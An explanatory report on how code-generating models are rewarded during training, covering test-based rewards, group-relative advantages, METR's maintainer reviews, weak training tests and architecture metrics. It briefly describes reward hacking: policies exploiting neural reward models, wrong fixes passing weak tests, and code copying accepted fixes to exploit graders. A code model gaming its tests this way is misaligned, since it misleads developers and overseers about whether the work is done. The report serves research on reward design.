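# Reward models for code quality and unclear intent in code-generating models

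## How is a code-writing model rewarded, and what can the reward miss?

A code-generating model is a large language model that writes or changes a program in response to a request in ordinary language. Developers use these models through tools like GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Some of these tools complete a line as the developer types. Others work as coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit a whole repository (the files that make up a software project) with little supervision.

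*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey by a large group of universities and companies, covers the life cycle of a code-writing model. The model first trains on text and code (pre-training), then learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions instead of imitating examples. A scoring procedure grades these solutions, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

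The policy is the model being trained. The intent is what the developer wants, including what the request leaves unsaid. The specification is the written statement of what the code must do, such as a request, a bug report or a set of project guidelines. Training cannot score a program directly against the intent, so it uses a proxy reward, a number that stands in for how well the program meets that intent. For code, this is usually a test-based reward, which depends only on whether the code passes a set of tests.

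*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a teaching version of a test-based reward in about twenty lines of Python. The function saves the candidate program and the tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1 if they all pass. It returns 0 if any test fails or the run exceeds a time limit, which is three seconds by default. Its inputs are the program, the tests and the time limit, but not the developer's request.

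The main alternative is a reward model, a second model that scores outputs in place of tests or alongside them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 66,000 preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same request with one marked as better. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and the company kept only pairs with a clear average difference. Training on such pairs, usually with the Bradley-Terry objective, produces a model that gives any answer a single score. DeepSeek used this reward model for general requests but not for mathematics or code, because it had found that models being trained learn to exploit neural reward models in long training runs.

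### The training loop

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. At each training step, the company drew 32 questions and had the policy write 16 answers to each. For programming-contest questions, the scoring procedure compiled each answer and ran it against predetermined test cases. The algorithm then adjusted the policy's parameters to make answers more probable if they scored above the average for their question and less probable if they scored below it. To keep each adjustment small, the algorithm limited how much one update could gain by changing an answer's probability, and it penalized the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

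The comparison rests on the group-relative advantage, which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024):

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises the probability of an answer and a negative one lowers it. When the reward arrives only at the end, as it does with tests, every token (word fragment) of an answer gets the same advantage, so a needless block of code is reinforced as much as the line that makes the program work.

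### A worked example: the export button

Suppose a developer asks for "an export button for the report". The report is a long table on a web page, and the repository already has a helper function that writes a table to a file. The tests load a sample report that fits on one screen, press the button and check that the exported file contains the right data. The policy writes four solutions.

| Solution | What it does | Tests | Reward | Advantage |
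|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exports every row, using the existing helper | pass | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | Exports every row, but repeats the helper's logic in new code | pass | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | Exports only the rows visible on the screen; the developer wanted all of them | pass | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | Crashes when the user presses the button | fail | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75. The three passing solutions are 0.25 above it, and D is 0.75 below. The variance is (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) ÷ 4 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Dividing each solution's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D. Training therefore reinforces the two flawed solutions as strongly as the sound one.

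The tie remains under other conventions, though the figures change. With the sample standard deviation, which divides by three here instead of four, the advantages are +0.5 and −1.5. *ExecCritic* (2026), a recipe for coding agents, subtracts the group mean when it trains its test-writing agent but does not divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.25 and −0.75.

For pass-or-fail rewards, *SPPO* (2026) derives a closed-form formula for the advantage. If a share p of the group passes, each passing answer gets √((1−p)/p) and each failing answer gets −√(p/(1−p)), so a passing answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers pass. If B had been grouped with three crashing solutions, p would be 0.25 and B's advantage would be +1.73, three times its value in the table. A flawed solution that passes therefore gains most on hard tasks, where the group contains nothing better.

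In the opposite case, all four solutions pass. Every reward is 1, so the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are all zero. Implementations avoid dividing by zero with a small floor, like the one in *OR Else* (2026), and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from the group, even if half the solutions have the fault of B or C. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups in which everything passes or everything fails, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. *CodeMidas* (2026), which trains coding agents on test results with no reward model, likewise keeps only tasks with both successful and failed attempts.

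How often this happens depends on the pass rate. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G answers is unanimous as p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is now the chance that any one answer passes. At a pass rate of 75%, about 32% of groups of four are unanimous, but only 1% of groups of sixteen. At 95%, 44% of groups of sixteen are unanimous. So as a policy gets better at passing a given set of tests, it has less to learn from them, even if the passing code still has faults.

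Partial credit also leaves A, B and C tied. *SETA* (2026), which trains agents to work in a command-line terminal, rewards the fraction of tests passed and adds a bonus of 0.2 for passing them all. This raised the share of tasks with useful variation in reward from 49% to 86%. But A, B and C pass every test, so each would score 1.2.

Suppose a finer reward scored A at 1 but B and C at 0.5. In a group with two copies of A, one B and one C, all passing, the test-based reward gives every sample an advantage of zero. Under the finer reward, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so both copies of A get an advantage of +1, while B and C get −1. A richer reward is attractive because it can distinguish between passing solutions in this way. However, because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, they would still be +1 and −1 if the scores differed by only 0.01. In a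 group where everything passes, a scorer's small errors of taste can therefore affect training as strongly as large differences in score would.

### Faults in the code and faults of intent

B is a fault of architecture. Architecture is how code is divided into parts and how those parts depend on one another, and it determines how hard the code is to change later. The button works today, but anyone who changes the file format will have to find and change two pieces of code instead of one. If they miss the copy, the two will no longer match.

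The repository contains everything needed to detect when an agent rewrites an existing function instead of calling it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this check in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* They gave coding agents 75 chains of five successive requests on five open-source Python libraries, and let each agent's own code accumulate from one request to the next. A program then parsed the code and counted an existing function as rewritten if the new code did not call it but called at least 80% of the functions that the existing function calls. Averaged over eight combinations of model and agent software, the share of chains containing such a rewrite rose from 13.8% at the first request to 50.8% at the fifth, while pass rates barely changed.

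That share is cumulative and can only rise, so part of the increase comes from the design. In a more informative second experiment, Ma and colleagues varied what they told one model, Qwen3.7-plus, about the functions it had already written. When the model saw a short list of those functions, an average of 46.7% of chains contained a copy, compared with 70.7% when it saw the complete source code. The agent passed 71.9% of test cases in one setting and 70.2% in the other, so a test-based reward would have rated the two almost the same. The short list came with encouragement to reuse, so the experiment does not isolate why it helped. Across the eight combinations, those that reused more repository code generally passed more tests too, but within this one model's work the pass rate barely reflected the difference in copying.

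C is harder because its code may be clean, short and well placed. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) treats intent as the set of all programs the user would accept, and calls a program correct if it is in that set. C is outside the set only because this developer wanted all the rows, a requirement they did not write down.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". The paper's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both results fit the request. A test that states the expected output would show which result the user wanted, but someone has to know the right output first, and Lahiri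 writes that the intent "exists only in the user's head".

The same is true of the export button. A test with a sample report longer than the screen would catch C, but only if whoever wrote the test knew that the developer wanted every row. A second developer might send the same request about the same repository, but filter the table before exporting and want only the rows on the screen. For this developer, C is right and A is wrong. A scorer that works only from the request, the repository and the code must give C the same mark for both developers, so one of the marks will be wrong however closely the scorer analyzes the code.

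A scorer can still guess well. If every other export button in the project exports all rows, that is decent evidence that this one should too. B's fault isn't wholly objective either, since the developer may be planning to delete the helper next week. The two faults differ by degree, but the difference matters because scoring B better requires a better reading of the code, while scoring C better requires more information about the developer.

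Deliberate choices in building test suites for training can widen the gap. *SETA* removes tests that enforce conventions the instructions do not state. This is fair to the policy, which should not lose reward for breaking a hidden rule. But it would probably also remove a test for "all rows", the only part of the reward that could distinguish C from A.

### Where rewards come from

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorts rewards into three families. Tool-grounded rewards come from deterministic checks, such as compiling the code, running tests, measuring how much of a program the tests exercise, or applying other analysis tools. Reference-based rewards compare the output with a known good answer. Learned evaluators are models that score the output, and the survey also places human preferences in this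 family. Execution remains the dominant source of rewards, while preference-based rewards are growing fastest.

Splitting the families further helps with the export button example. Static checks, which analyse code without running it, can catch problems that tests cannot, and the developer who made the request knows something that a model cannot learn from other people's judgements.

| Source of reward | Can it mark down B? | Can it mark down C? |
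|---|---|---|
| Execution (tests) | No, because B works | Only if a test covers rows off the screen |
| Static checks | Yes, if the tool detects duplicated logic | No |
| Similarity to a reference | Partly, if the reference calls the helper | Partly, if the reference exports all rows |
| Trained models | Yes, if they read the repository and learned to penalise duplication | Only by a guess from context |
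| People | Yes, if the reviewer notices | Yes, if the person is the developer who asked |

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes SWE-RL as using a similarity reward, which scores a repair by how closely its text matches the repair the project accepted. The accepted repair reflects its author's choices about structure and behaviour, including unstated ones. However, a sound solution loses marks if it is written differently, and a near-copy with one fatal error keeps most of them.

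A reward model trained on test results may provide no information beyond the tests themselves. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a verifier that examines a coding agent's work and answers yes or no. The verifier earns +1 when its answer agrees with the test results and −1 when it does not. A verifier that maximised this reward would approve A, B and C and reject only D.

Human reviewers can also overlook redundant code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers review before accepting) from AI agents and human developers. The agents' changes contained more code that, like B, does the same job as existing code in different words, yet reviewers reacted less negatively to them. A reward based only on those reactions would favour B.

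Most systems that use several sources add their scores with fixed weights. Masud and colleagues warn against sums in which a good proxy score can make up for failed tests. If tests and tidiness each counted for half, a tidy D would score 0.5, the same as a working but untidy B. Masud and colleagues prefer designs such as Posterior-GRPO, which applies its preference score only after the code has passed the tests. Under that rule, D earns nothing however tidy it is, and the preference score only needs to rank A, B and C.

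## How often does code that passes its tests fall short of what developers want?

The export button example is invented. The most direct evidence of how common solutions like B and C are comes from a study published in March 2026 by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written patches (code changes), nearly all of which had already passed their tests.

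### METR's review by maintainers

The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. An automated grader checks each solution with tests taken from the project. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of these projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues.

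The maintainers reviewed 296 GitHub pull requests written by five AI models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5). METR did not tell them which pull requests came from an AI. They either accepted each one or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They had to work without continuous integration (the automatic checks that projects run on each proposed change), so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones.

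For its main results, METR assumed maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated grader. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues. The grader had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues.

### Adjusting for noise in the reviews

Maintainers do not always agree about what is good enough. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The grader's scores stay the same because all of the human-written changes pass its tests.

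After this adjustment, the grader's pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' merge rate. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. According to METR's summary, roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

The average rates can also be calculated from the two gaps. If m is the unadjusted merge rate, then m ÷ 0.68 − m equals the 10.7-point difference between the gaps, so m is about 23%. That puts the average pass rate at about 58% and the adjusted merge rate at about 33%. The maintainers therefore turned down about 61% of the patches that passed, or about 42% after the adjustment, and the "roughly half" figure falls between these two percentages.

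The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human-written changes. A simple 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so an unadjusted score of 34% could become anything from 42% to 62% after adjustment. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some human-written changes, since these were already part of their projects. That would raise the baseline and make the models look worse than they are.

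METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes met this standard. The models' adjusted scores were still about half of what the grader gave them, so reviewers' fussiness about finishing touches does not fully explain the gap.

### Why the maintainers said no

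Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch. "Core functionality" meant the patch had bugs or did not fix the issue. "Breaks other code" meant it damaged something else in the project. "Code quality" meant the code was verbose or did not follow the project's standards. Solution B, which repeats an existing helper, would probably count as a code quality problem. Solution C would count as a failure of core functionality if the reviewer knew the developer wanted every row.

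The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed review far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its test-passing patches had faults in their core functionality. METR saw little improvement in the merge rate with Claude 4 Opus, but many issues moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

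These categories do not isolate poor architecture, since "code quality" covers everything from awkward style to bad structure. The human-written changes in METR's sample also altered about 17 lines on average, which leaves few opportunities for architectural mistakes. The study probably provides even less evidence about unclear intent, because people had already screened the benchmark to remove tests that would reject valid fixes.

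### Is the gap growing?

METR also compared how quickly the two scores improved across model release dates. The table shows the size of the gap and how much it widened per year, with standard errors in brackets. All rows except the second use the adjusted scores.

| Comparison | Gap, in percentage points | Widening per year, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
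| Only models that were state of the art at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but the trend is less certain. The 9.6 points are significant only at the 10% level. The trend largely disappears without GPT-5, and it reverses in scikit-learn. METR treats the trend as weak evidence.

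Even if the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate is really widening, newer models aren't necessarily writing worse code. Suppose maintainers always accept 58% of passing patches, the adjusted average. If the pass rate rises by 20 points, the merge rate rises by only 11.6 points, so the gap grows by 8.4 points even though the passing code is as good as before.

The difference between pytest and scikit-learn is also hard to interpret. The pytest figures come from a single maintainer, so pytest's larger gap could reflect either the project's standards or that maintainer's own strictness.

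### What METR does not claim

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code. METR thinks that better prompting could probably fix many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards. If so, the models already have much of the needed ability, and a richer reward would mainly have to make them use it without being asked. Prompting would help less with C, because the developer would have to notice the missing requirement before adding it to the prompt.

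The review also differed from normal work because the maintainers had no continuous integration and the issues were old. METR tested only one agent setup and no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and it notes that later models might do better.

### An earlier study with a stricter standard

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, found a larger gap in a smaller sample. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. Its code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, and none was ready to merge.

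Four of those 15 had passed all the tests, but each still had several kinds of fault:

| Fault | Share of the four passing pull requests |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 50% |
| Wrong or missing core functionality | 25% |

METR estimated that these four would take a person 26 minutes each to fix, compared with an average of 42 minutes for all 15. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the passing code would have saved much of the work but not all of it. The estimates are rough, and the people who made them had not written the original code.

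One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emoji and other characters made of several parts. The human version calls a function that counts such characters. The agent instead wrote a new helper that finds every boundary between characters, then counted the boundaries. The tests check the function's name, number of arguments and results, so they don't detect this difference.

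The two studies are not directly comparable. In 2025, METR's own staff reviewed the pull requests and could fail one for lacking tests or documentation. The 2025 tasks were also much larger, with human-written changes averaging more than 500 lines, according to METR. Both projects have high standards, and METR expects agents to do better on tests and documentation in projects with lower standards.

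### Weak tests in training data

METR studied tests used to evaluate models, but tests used to train them have similar weaknesses. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by employees of the data company Snowflake, audited three public collections of training tasks for coding agents. Each task consists of an issue, a set of tests and a known correct fix. The usual quality check only confirms that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. 17,861 tasks passed this check.

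Liu and colleagues then gave an AI agent the tests, the correct fix and a command line. The agent wrote plausible but wrong fixes and ran the tests on them. For 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong fix earned the full reward.

Snowflake gives an example from Amaranth, a Python library. Python had renamed one of its classes from EnumMeta to EnumType, and the issue was a request for Amaranth to do the same. The tests only check that the name EnumType can be imported. A single line that makes EnumType another name for EnumMeta passes all 20 tests without renaming anything.

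A developer could write that line in good faith, and the tests could not flag it. Code that exploits the grader, for example by copying the accepted fix from the project's history, is a different problem that calls for a more secure test environment rather than a better measure of quality.

The 30% is the share of tasks where a wrong fix can earn the reward, but it doesn't measure how often a policy would write one. Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring this with a training experiment. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 of the weak tasks and trained the same small model twice, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. After 250 steps, the model trained on the original tests passed in all eight attempts on 40.9% of its tasks. With the stronger tests, the figure was 29.0%. The researchers attribute the difference to wrong fixes that passed the original tests. If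 they are right, nearly three in ten of the tasks that the first model seemed to have mastered were not solved. All of these tasks were known to have weak tests, so the share in the full collection would be lower.

The stronger tests also produced a better model. It solved 59.1% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the model trained with the weaker tests never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. But most of the comparisons rest on a single training run, and SWE-bench Verified also uses tests to score solutions. The experiment therefore shows that training with better tests helps a model fix more bugs, but not that it helps the model write code a maintainer would accept.

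### Evidence from companies

If agents often produce code that works but needs revision, reviewers in companies should be sending more code back. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University looked for this in data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering work. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of their paper, reports a sample of 718 firms and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026.

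According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, Chen and Stratton worked out when each firm began using AI tools, then applied difference-in-differences. This method compares how a firm changes after adoption with how other firms change over the same period, to remove trends that affect all of them.

After firms adopted agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the number of completed tasks did not change significantly. The average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Pipeline Mag reports that reviewers requested changes on about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%. Pull requests stayed about the same size, so their length does not explain the increase.

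This fits METR's findings, but it does not show that the code got worse. Firms may have become stricter at the same time. One engineer told Chen and Stratton in an interview that after AI-generated code caused outages, new rules required a senior developer to approve it. Developers may also have given agents different kinds of work. Difference-in-differences cannot separate these changes from a decline in code quality if they happened when firms adopted agents. In an earlier version of the study, with 500 companies, however, Jellyfish reported that code quality did not seem to be suffering.

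Other field data look more favourable to agents. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that projects merged about 80% of agents' pull requests, whether one person or several handled them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that open-source projects accepted most pull requests written with Claude Code, usually with little human modification. These figures are compatible with METR's because developers in the field choose which tasks to give an agent and can correct its work before and after submitting it. Reviewers can also overlook problems such as duplicated code, so a merge doesn't guarantee quality.

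Differences between projects also complicate such comparisons. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long pull requests take to resolve lies between repositories. If agents are more common in projects that review quickly, the agents will look better than they are. Comparing code within the same project avoids this problem but leaves much less data. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) could use only 31 repositories for such a comparison of code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent.

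### What this means for a test-based reward

In METR's sample, test results were strong evidence against patches that failed but only weak evidence for patches that passed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that tests can also reject correct solutions, but they remain useful for filtering out code that does not work.

METR's averages allow a rough estimate of how much flawed code a test-based reward reinforces. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a request and nine pass the tests, close to the average pass rate of 58%. After the adjustment for noise, maintainers would accept about five of the nine and send back the other four. A test-based reward gives all nine the same advantage of +0.88, so over two-fifths of the positive reinforcement goes to code that a maintainer would not merge.

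Training with a test-based reward can make flawed passing code more common without making passing code worse on average. If training raises the probability of all passing answers by the same factor, the fraction of passing answers that are flawed stays the same, but they make up a larger share of all answers. In METR's sample, about 24% of all patches passed the tests but fell short of the adjusted merge standard. If training raised the pass rate to 100% without changing the balance between good and flawed passing patches, that share would rise to 42%. The test-based reward would then be at its maximum, so further training on the same tests could not reduce the share.

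Stronger tests would catch some of these patches, especially those that do not fix the issue or that break other code. They would do little to catch correct but badly written code. A reward based on maintainers' decisions could penalize such code, but those decisions are noisy too. A reward that copied the verdicts in METR's study would have rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

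## Can poor architecture be measured?

Maintainers can recognise poor architecture, but they cannot review hundreds of answers at every training step, so a reward needs an automatic measure to penalise it. Researchers have tried calculating metrics from the code, writing a check for the design fault that a particular task is likely to produce, and making further changes to the code to see how well they go.

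### Metrics calculated from the code

Cyclomatic complexity, a static metric, counts the independent paths through a function. It equals one plus the number of decision points, so a function with two if-statements and a loop has a complexity of 4. Cognitive complexity also counts branches but adds a penalty for nesting them. Halstead volume measures size by counting operators and the values they act on. The Maintainability Index combines several such measures into one score. Duplication metrics measure the share of lines that repeat the structure of other lines.

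*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used metrics of this kind to follow code as agents kept extending it. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each problem's first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and extends its own code, with no memory of its earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program must do, and the agent never sees the tests, so it has to choose the internal structure itself. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and finally for Go, Rust and Java, so an agent that ties its first version to Python will have to rewrite it later.

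Orlanski and colleagues track two measures. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex:

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose the program behind the export button has the functions below. Each cell gives the complexity, number of lines and resulting mass. Solution A calls the existing helper, write_table. Solution B repeats the helper's logic inside the function that handles clicks or in a new function.

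| Function | A | B, copy inside the click handler | B, copy in a new function |
|---|---|---|---|
| load_report | 3, 16 lines: 12 | 3, 16 lines: 12 | 3, 16 lines: 12 |
| format_cell | 4, 9 lines: 12 | 4, 9 lines: 12 | 4, 9 lines: 12 |
| write_table | 6, 25 lines: 30 | 6, 25 lines: 30 | 6, 25 lines: 30 |
| on_click | 10, 25 lines: 50 | 15, 49 lines: 105 | 10, 25 lines: 50 |
| export_rows | – | – | 6, 25 lines: 30 |
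| Total mass | 104 | 159 | 134 |
| Erosion | 0 | 105 ÷ 159 = 0.66 | 0 |

Copying the logic into the click handler pushes the handler over the threshold and raises erosion from 0 to 0.66. Putting the same copy in a new function leaves erosion at 0, although the duplication is just as bad.

The second measure, verbosity, covers this gap. It is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. In the last column, the helper and its copy make up 50 of the program's 100 lines, so verbosity is at least 0.5 if the duplicate detector recognises both. The detector could still miss the copy if an agent reorganised it enough.

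Across 15 agents, erosion rose in 77% of trajectories (complete runs by an agent through one problem) and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one extreme example, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints of one problem, with the same pair of branches repeated for each of seven command-line options.

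Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python repositories. These averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the repositories. Growth rates are hard to compare, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature while a commit (a saved change) may alter a few lines. It is also unclear how closely erosion tracks what developers value. Erosion averaged 0.33 in projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in those with at least 10,000, so it barely separates hobby projects from major frameworks.

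### Asking for better code

METR expected better prompting to fix many of the quality problems its maintainers found. Orlanski and colleagues tested this on three models with an "anti-slop" prompt that listed patterns to avoid. In the table, an agent passes a checkpoint only if its code passes all the tests, including those from earlier checkpoints.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed | Cost per checkpoint |
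|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The prompt made the code much cleaner by these measures, but in most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Only GPT 5.4 with this prompt finished with better scores than it started with. A second prompt, which made the agent plan before coding, affected quality less and reduced correctness slightly more on average.

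If erosion makes code harder to extend, cleaner code should help an agent at later checkpoints. But GPT 5.5 passed 18 of the 196 checkpoints, down from 29. The prompt may have drawn the model's attention away from the required behaviour, so this is weak evidence against the metric. Still, it shows that the score can improve a lot without the agent getting any better at extending the code.

Static metrics can also disagree. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) compared code from 20 models with the code developers had written for the same projects. Fifteen of the models scored better than the developers on Pylint, a tool that mostly checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index. For those 15 models, the choice of metric would therefore determine whether a reward favoured the model's code or the developers'.

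The models in SWE-CI also changed fewer lines than the developers did, which seems to conflict with the verbosity that Orlanski and colleagues found. Differences in set-up probably explain much of this. Agents in SWE-CI had instructions to make only necessary changes to existing projects, whereas agents in SlopCodeBench wrote whole programs.

### Checks written for one task

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate structural check for each of 21 small C++ tasks, whereas a general metric has to apply the same rule to every program. Each task makes one design fault easy to commit, such as duplicating existing logic or making a module depend on something it does not need. A solution must pass both hidden behavioural tests and the hidden structural check.

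One task closely resembles the export button. The repository already has code that parses and validates filters, and the agent must add a shorthand for typing them, such as "status=open, priority=3". A good solution converts the shorthand into the existing representation and passes it on, while a poor one builds a second parser. The check looks for signs of a second parser, such as calls that convert text to numbers, or repeated field names and error messages outside the validation files.

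Zhu and colleagues tested 23 configurations, some using a model alone and others using an agent, which gave 483 outcomes. In 64 of them (13.3%), the code behaved correctly but had the wrong structure. About 175 more (36.2%) were complete solutions. Therefore, about 27% of the roughly 239 solutions that passed the tests failed the structural check.

Agents solved 45.0% of cases, compared with 28.2% for models working alone. Success was lowest, at 4.3%, on tasks about dependencies between modules. However, the 21 tasks cover nine kinds of fault, so the figure for each kind is based on very few tasks.

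These checks can detect B directly, but they depend on the author's idea of good design. In another task, the agent had to make an addition function work for four types of number. Seventeen configurations wrote a separate one-line function for each type, and the check failed them because a single generic function would also handle a fifth type without further changes. Some maintainers might reasonably prefer the four short functions. Searching for particular names and calls can also give the wrong result. An agent could avoid part of the filter check by writing a duplicate parser with a different conversion function. A legitimate use of the forbidden call would trigger the check.

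Such a check takes almost no effort to run, but somebody has to design it together with the task. Designing checks for the thousands of training tasks in Snowflake's audit would take far more work than designing them for 21 tasks.

### Measuring the cost of later changes

The most direct measure of architecture is how later work on the code goes. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, define the maintenance cost of a program as the expected cost of all the changes it will need:

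M(C₀) = expected value of Σ γⁱ × cost of changing Cᵢ into Cᵢ₊₁

C₀ is the original program, C₁ is the program after one change, and γ is a discount factor that sets how much later changes count. Nobody can list all future changes, so Wang and colleagues sample several possible next changes and average the effort each one takes. For the export button, the sample might include adding a column and switching to a new file format, which would take more effort in B than in A.

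Their benchmark, MaintainBench, applies this to more than 500 Python problems. It changes exercises from existing benchmarks in four ways: extending what the program does, altering its interface, changing its data structures and adding error handling. Wang and colleagues report that their system, which plans a design before writing code, improves these measures by more than 60%. However, the original exercises are mostly short, self-contained problems with little architecture to get wrong. The benchmark also stops after one change, so it misses faults that emerge only after several.

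SWE-CI follows code over a longer period. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real project and aims for a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits newer. One agent, the architect, studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements. A second agent, the programmer, implements them. The cycle repeats up to 20 times.

After each round, the normalised change a gives the agent's progress:

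a = (tests passed now − tests passed at the start) ÷ (tests passed by the target version − tests passed at the start)

If the code passes fewer tests than at the start, the denominator becomes the number passed at the start, so breaking everything gives −1. EvoScore is then a weighted average over the N rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ × a(cᵢ) ÷ Σ γⁱ, for i = 1 to N

Here γ is at least 1, so later rounds count at least as much as earlier ones. Suppose the old version passes 40 tests and the target passes 60. One agent's code passes 56, 52 and 48 tests over three rounds, and another's passes 48, 52 and 56. With γ = 1, both score 0.6. With γ = 2, the declining code scores 0.51 and the improving code scores 0.69.

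Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in over half of them. However, the agents were not allowed to run the tests, which probably made breakages more common than in ordinary work.

EvoScore also mixes the quality of the code with the skill of the agent changing it. A weak model will score badly even if its earlier code is tidy, and a strong one may succeed even if that code is messy. Isolating the effect of the inherited code requires the same agent to attempt the same later task from two starting points.

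### Building on agent code and human code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou et al., 2026) makes this comparison with a framework called CodeThread. It takes a task from an existing benchmark, such as SWE-bench Verified, and removes the bodies of some functions from the repository. An agent then writes new ones. CodeThread keeps the result only if it passes the existing tests and does not already solve the benchmark task. The agent then attempts that task twice, once on the agent-written version and once on the original human code.

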